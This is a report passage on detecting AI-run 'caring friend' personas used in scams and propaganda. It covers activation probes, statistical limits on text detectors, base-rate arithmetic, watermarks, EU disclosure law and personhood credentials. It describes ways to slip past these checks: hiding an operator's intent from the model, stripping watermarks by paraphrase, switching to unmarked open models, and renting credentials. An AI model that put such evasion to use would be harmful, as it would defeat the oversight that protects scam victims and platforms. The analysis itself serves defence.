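Activation monitoring is already a practical option for companies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes can require less computation than using another language model to read every reply, because they reuse activations the model has already computed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor for hacking requests that works with one particular model and requires access to its activations.

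A social media platform or a victim receives only text, so neither can examine the activations of the model that wrote a message. A platform could feed the text into its own model and record that model's activations. But this would measure the values expressed in the text, and a message from a kind person could score the same as one from a kind persona. It would not recover the original model's activations or show whether a prompt was involved. If an operator runs an open model on a private computer, only the operator can examine its activations.

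Even a company with full access to the model's internals may find nothing wrong with a caring-friend persona used to steal from people, because the operator can plan the theft without revealing it to the model. Monitors calibrated on the default assistant should work best on personas close to it, but a kind persona like this one has no harmful trait for them to detect.

A company could instead check whether the model is pretending, since the caring friend has to claim to be human. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical figures such as Darwin. Prompts reliably made the models assert outdated beliefs in character, but a probe for truth showed little change in how the models represented those beliefs internally. A mismatch between what a model writes and what it represents as true might therefore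 reveal that it is playing a part. This result conflicts somewhat with the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found, perhaps because their role-plays stayed on the disputed subject for several turns.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested factual beliefs, whereas a value such as caring about one's friends is neither true nor false. A false claim to be human is closer to what they tested, but models also make such claims for novelists, game designers and companion apps. If a scammer's account and a companion app used the same model, prompt and incoming messages, the activations would be the same, apart from any randomness in the choice of words.

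## Theory: how accurate detection can be, and what identity checks add

Anyone trying to detect a synthetic persona from outside the company that runs the model has to rely on the persona's messages and account. The accuracy of a detector that uses only the messages is limited by how much human and machine writing differ. Computer scientists agree on the mathematics of this limit but disagree about how much it matters in practice.

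### The limit for a single post

The limit depends on total variation distance, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. If $P(x)$ is the probability that a person writes the text $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the probability that a machine writes it, the distance is

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

It is 0 if people and machines write every text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text. Suppose that posts came in only three styles:

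| Writer | Casual | Neutral | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Machine | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The differences are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points, and half their sum gives a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2. The best possible test labels casual posts human and formal posts machine-written, and guesses at random for neutral ones. It correctly labels 65% of the human posts and 55% of the machine-written ones, or 60% overall if the two are equally common. In general, the best accuracy for two equally common sources is $(1+TV)/2$. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) gives the equivalent minimum error, $\frac{1}{2}(1-TV)$.

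In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used this distance to limit a common measure of detectors, the AUROC. This is the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so guessing scores 0.5. At a distance of 0.2, no detector can score above 0.68. The distance also limits how many machine texts a detector can catch without accusing people:

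$$\text{share of machine texts caught} \le \text{false positive rate} + TV$$

At a distance of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human posts can catch at most 21% of machine-written posts. Catching 90% at the same false-positive rate would require a distance of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected the distance between human and model text to shrink as models improved, which would make reliable detection harder. Their evidence was that larger versions of GPT-2 seemed closer to human writing than smaller ones. But nobody can calculate the true distance for real text, because there are too many possible texts. They instead sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, which hides most differences in wording.

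So far, their expectation has not come true for long texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked leading models whether a person or an AI had written each of about 36,000 documents, which averaged 751 words. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated documents and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the English human ones. By the inequality above, the distance between the two sets of documents must be at least about 0.97. Across 61 models, accuracy closely tracked general ability, so models have evidently improved faster at recognising machine prose than at disguising it.

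The mathematical limit still holds, but these documents were far from it. A social media post might be close to it, because it is much shorter. A persona prompt could also make a model's writing more like that of a particular kind of person, but Desai and colleagues did not test value prompts.

### What more posts can add

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that investigators seldom have to judge an account by one post. Even a small difference between human and AI-generated text becomes detectable if they can collect enough text from the account.

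The reasoning starts from the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ over all texts and equals $1-TV$. The smaller of two numbers is never greater than the square root of their product, so the overlap is at most $\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}$. For one post, this sum is at most $\sqrt{1-TV^2}$. For $n$ independent posts, it is multiplied by itself $n$ times, which gives

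$$TV_n \ge 1-(1-TV^2)^{n/2}$$

With a distance of 0.2 and 100 posts, the right-hand side is $1-(1-0.2^2)^{50}$, or 0.87. The best test is then right at least 93% of the time, up from 60% for one post. In the example with three styles, the actual figure would be about 99%.

Detecting smaller differences requires many more posts. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the number needed grows with $1/TV^2$, so halving the distance from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the number for the same guarantee from 100 to about 400. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, explains that the limit for a single text is too pessimistic if it ignores how many texts are available and how long they are.

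Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news and encyclopedia passages. As the passages got longer, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9. When a simple classifier judged two passages from the same source together, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. That gain is suspiciously large, because if the classifier's scores followed bell curves, a second, independent and equally informative passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. The way the researchers built the pairs may have made the task easier.

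The victim of a caring friend persona may have the best evidence for detecting it, because a persona that writes every day for weeks produces far more text than most public accounts, and the victim can read all of it. Checking that text would be cheap, since Desai and colleagues put the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per thousand documents. However, they tested complete documents, not bundles of short chat messages, and a victim who trusts the friend has no reason to check.

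### Why real posts fall short of the theory

The calculation for 100 posts assumes that each one provides fresh evidence. Real posts often repeat the same subject, argument or joke. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to posts that come in related groups, and found that stronger links within a group increase the number of posts needed. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss:

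$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(c-1)\rho}$$

Here $c$ is the number of posts in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between posts in the same group. If 100 posts fall into ten groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much evidence as about 18 independent posts, and the guaranteed accuracy at a distance of 0.2 drops from 93% to about 65%.

People whose natural style resembles a machine's are a more serious problem, as they also are for a detector that averages its scores over an account's history. Suppose that 2% of people write casual, neutral and formal posts in the same proportions as the machine in the example. A detector can't distinguish these people from the machine however many posts it examines, so if it catches nearly all the machine's accounts, it will also flag nearly all of theirs. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) makes this argument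 about universities, concluding that if some students write as AI does, any detector judging a single text must trade missed cases against false accusations.

The best possible test also requires knowing how likely a person would be to write any given text, and how likely the machine would be. Nobody knows either probability. The machine's probability changes with the model and prompt, which the operator chooses. Human writing may also change as people get used to reading and editing AI text. The theorems therefore describe the best detector that could exist, which a platform may be unable to build.

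### A million accounts

Even an accurate detector can flag more real people than synthetic accounts if synthetic accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1% are synthetic (the base rate). Its detector catches 95% of the synthetic accounts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the accounts that belong to real people (its false positive rate). It will flag 9,500 synthetic accounts and 49,500 real ones, so about five out of six flagged accounts will belong to real people.

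If $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flagged accounts that are really synthetic is

$$\frac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)}$$

The table applies this formula to a million accounts, with sensitivity fixed at 95%.

| Base rate | False positive rate | Synthetic accounts flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
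| 1% | 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |

Lowering the false positive rate helps much more than catching the last few synthetic accounts. At a base rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 5%, perfect sensitivity would raise the share in the last column from 16% to only 17%.

At the 0.01% error rate that Desai and colleagues measured, a detector would wrongly flag 99 of 990,000 people. That rate is based on a single error in 9,687 documents, so the true rate could be about 0.05%, or 495 people. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of newly published news articles that a commercial detector had classified as human-written. That rate would mean 4,950 people flagged, though some of those articles may have been AI-generated. Short posts would probably produce more errors.

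Platforms also don't know the base rate, and it is hard to work out from a detector's results. In the example, the detector flags 5.9% of all accounts. If its false positive rate is 5%, as the platform believes, 1% of accounts are synthetic. If the false positive rate is actually 4%, about 2% are synthetic, and if it is 5.9%, there may be none. The reported share of flagged accounts is therefore a poor guide to the number of bots unless someone has measured the false positive rate precisely on similar users.

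A second check can remove many of the errors. If another detector with the same error rates checked the 59,000 flagged accounts, it would flag 9,025 synthetic ones and 2,475 people, raising the synthetic share to 78%. But this works only if the two detectors' errors are unrelated. Two text detectors would probably both flag the same formal writers, so the second check should use something other than style.

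### Four things a detector might be asked to find

A detector could look for machine-written text, an automated account, values that came from a prompt, or a deceptive purpose. Any of these can occur without the others, so a correct result for one may not show whether another is present.

| Case | Machine-written text | Automated account | Values from a prompt | Deceptive purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
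| Person who has a chatbot correct their English | Yes | No | No | No |
| Research simulation of people with different values | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Companion app that tells users it is an AI | Yes | Yes | Often | No |
| Scam worker who retypes a model's messages | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Scam worker who writes without a model | No | No | No | Yes |

A detector for value prompts would flag the research simulation, even though the simulation deceives nobody. The value-consistency test has a similar weakness, since it could show only that an account's values are unusually steady.

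Machine-written text has no agreed definition. Desai and colleagues' benchmarks label any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even in a set where the model changed a median of 2% of the words. The commercial detector Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a threshold. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* points out that students who brainstorm with AI and then write the text themselves don't fit either the human or the AI category.

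Desai and colleagues partly address this by asking separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas in 99% of a sample and the prose in 81%. This could protect many people who use writing aids from false accusations. It would not expose a fraudster who plans every message and has a model improve the wording, because the ideas are still a person's.

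For fraud and propaganda, the most important question is the operator's purpose, which no test of style can establish. Evidence of purpose has to come from what the operator does, such as asking for money, hiding who is paying, or running many accounts presented as independent.

### Marks added to the text

A detector can look for a mark that the model left in a text instead of guessing where the text came from. In a common kind of watermark, a secret key and the preceding text determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step, and the model slightly favours the green words. Readers don't notice this, but a program that has the key can recompute the split and count the green words.

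If half the vocabulary is green at each step, ordinary human text should contain about 50% green tokens (words or word fragments). Suppose a watermarked model's text contains 65%. A 200-token text would then have 130 green tokens, and the chance that unmarked text would have at least that many is below 1 in 50,000. A 25-token message would have about 16, which unmarked text would reach about one time in nine. Watermarks therefore work much better on articles than on chat messages.

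Unlike a style detector, a watermark detector doesn't require any knowledge of how people write. The lists of green words are effectively random, so a formal writer is no more likely to choose green words than a casual one, and the false positive rate can be calculated in advance. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that their limit hardly restricts watermark detection, because watermarking is designed to make the model's writing differ more from human writing.

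Watermarks have other weaknesses. Repeated paraphrasing by another model cut the detection of one watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%, and most readers still rated the paraphrased text highly for grammar and quality. People could also learn enough about a watermark to write text that falsely carries it, for example to embarrass the model's developer. Most importantly, watermarking only works against misuse if every major model has it. Otherwise, an operator can choose one that doesn't, including an open model on a private computer.

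Another option is a provenance record, a digitally signed note attached to a file that states where the file came from. These records suit images and video better than messages, because plain text has nowhere to store the note and copying the text leaves it behind. A company could also log everything its model writes and check whether a suspicious message appears in the log. This would require storing users' private conversations, and Sadasivan and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced the method's accuracy from 100% to below 60%.

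### Disclosure law in Europe

The European Union now requires some of these measures. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies that offer AI systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems already on the market. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave them this extension. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

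Three of the duties are relevant to synthetic personas. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for something other than private, non-professional purposes.

| Duty | Who has it | Where it leaves a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Design systems so that people know they are talking to an AI | Provider | A person who passes on the model's messages breaks the direct contact that the duty requires |
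| Mark generated content so that software can detect it | Provider | Short texts need no watermark under the accompanying code of practice |
| Label deepfakes, and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Private messages are not published, and text under human review and editorial responsibility is exempt |

The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the final version requires watermarks only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). The human debaters in the persuasion trial averaged 54 words per reply, so a persona with replies of similar length would usually fall below the threshold. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so that an investigator doesn't have to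 try each company's separately.

An ordinary recipient may not be able to check a longer message either. The law firm PLMJ reports that the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as less reliable and restricts it to specialists. This should prevent some false accusations by amateurs, but someone who doubts an online friend would need a specialist's help.

The duty to label published text fits some propaganda better. The French advertising agency that had Claude rewrite stories for false news sites would probably have had to label them, unless someone with editorial responsibility had actually reviewed them. Operators outside the EU are also covered if they intend their content to reach people there, according to guidelines the European Commission (2026) adopted in July. When the research group GovAI wrote *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, before the final code appeared,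 it was unclear whether the duties extended to an AI agent's likes and shares, which can create a false impression of popularity without any text to watermark.

The guidelines also exempt AI systems used only for scientific research, so a research simulation of value-prompted personas needs no labels. Social media platforms that only carry other people's AI content have no duties under Article 50, although the Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels. Article 50 covers open-source systems, but not someone who publishes only a model that others build into a system.

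Fraudsters who deploy these personas will mostly ignore the law, but the duties it places on providers can still help. If a commercial chatbot discloses that it is an AI and marks its output by default, an operator has to get around those features or find another model. Authorities can also use the law to penalise a company that sells undisclosed personas as a service. It is too early to know how well either will work, since the marking duty for older systems took effect only this week.

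### Proof that an account belongs to a person

With personhood credentials, a platform checks that an account holder is a real person instead of judging the text they post. An issuer, such as a government office, gives someone a digital credential after checking that they are a real person who hasn't already received one. When they open an account, their device proves to the platform that it holds a valid credential. With suitable cryptography, the platform learns neither their name nor which credential they used. It receives a code that is unique to that person on that platform, which lets it refuse a second account. Other platforms receive different codes for the same person, and the codes can't be matched.

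This would make large networks of personas harder to run. The operator linked to the United Arab Emirates would have needed about 300 people's credentials for its 300 supposedly independent influencers. Credentials would do much less against romance scams, because each worker could run an account with their own. A credential shows that a person once obtained it, but not that the same person writes the messages or has an honest purpose.

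Critics worry about privacy because an issuer has to check identities, and its records could leak or help a government find its opponents. If many websites demanded credentials, people might also lose the ability to keep separate accounts, such as one for work and one for discussing an illness. Supporters reply that the issuer need not learn where a credential is used, and that platforms could accept several issuers and allow each person a few accounts. These protections depend on careful design, and users would find them hard to verify.

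A credential also can't hide a person's writing style. In a test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2, without search tools, named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments and 69% of those by very active users. This weakens the promise that credential holders will stay anonymous, although the credential isn't the cause. It also weakens the case for leaving things as they are, since people who post a lot under a pseudonym are already easier to identify than they may think.

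Exclusion is a harder problem. Refugees, people without documents or smartphones, and people whose government refuses to recognise them might be unable to get a credential. If 2% of the 990,000 people in the earlier example couldn't get one, a strict requirement would shut out 19,800 of them. The requirement would exclude the same people everywhere, whereas a detector's mistakes might at least change when it is updated. Issuers could offer in-person checks and accept other kinds of evidence, such as a statement from a community organisation. Having more issuers also helps, but it lets a dishonest person collect several credentials unless the issuers compare their records, which would bring back the privacy problem.

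People can also lend or sell their credentials. Someone who doesn't use a platform loses little by renting out their right to an account there. At $20 a month each, 1,000 personas would cost an operator $20,000 a month, which a state could easily afford. This is still more expensive than using free accounts, and recruiting 1,000 lenders creates witnesses. Credentials could also expire, or a platform could block one after misuse. But blocking would punish people whose credentials were stolen and scam workers who were forced to hand theirs over, so both groups would need a way to appeal.

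A less drastic policy would keep credentials optional and use them to decide which accounts to examine. Suppose that on the platform with a million accounts, 90% of people have a credential, and operators have obtained one for 10% of their synthetic accounts. That leaves 99,000 people and 9,000 synthetic accounts without credentials, a base rate of about 8% instead of 1%. Run on these accounts, the detector with a 5% false positive rate would flag 8,550 synthetic accounts and 4,950 people, so 63% of the flagged accounts would be synthetic instead of 16%.

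The platform would miss the 1,000 synthetic accounts with credentials, and all 4,950 wrongly flagged accounts would belong to people without credentials, many of whom may already have trouble proving who they are. The platform should therefore respond to a flag with a mild, reversible measure, such as limiting messages to strangers until a person has reviewed the account. This would also slow down a scam worker who writes every message by hand.
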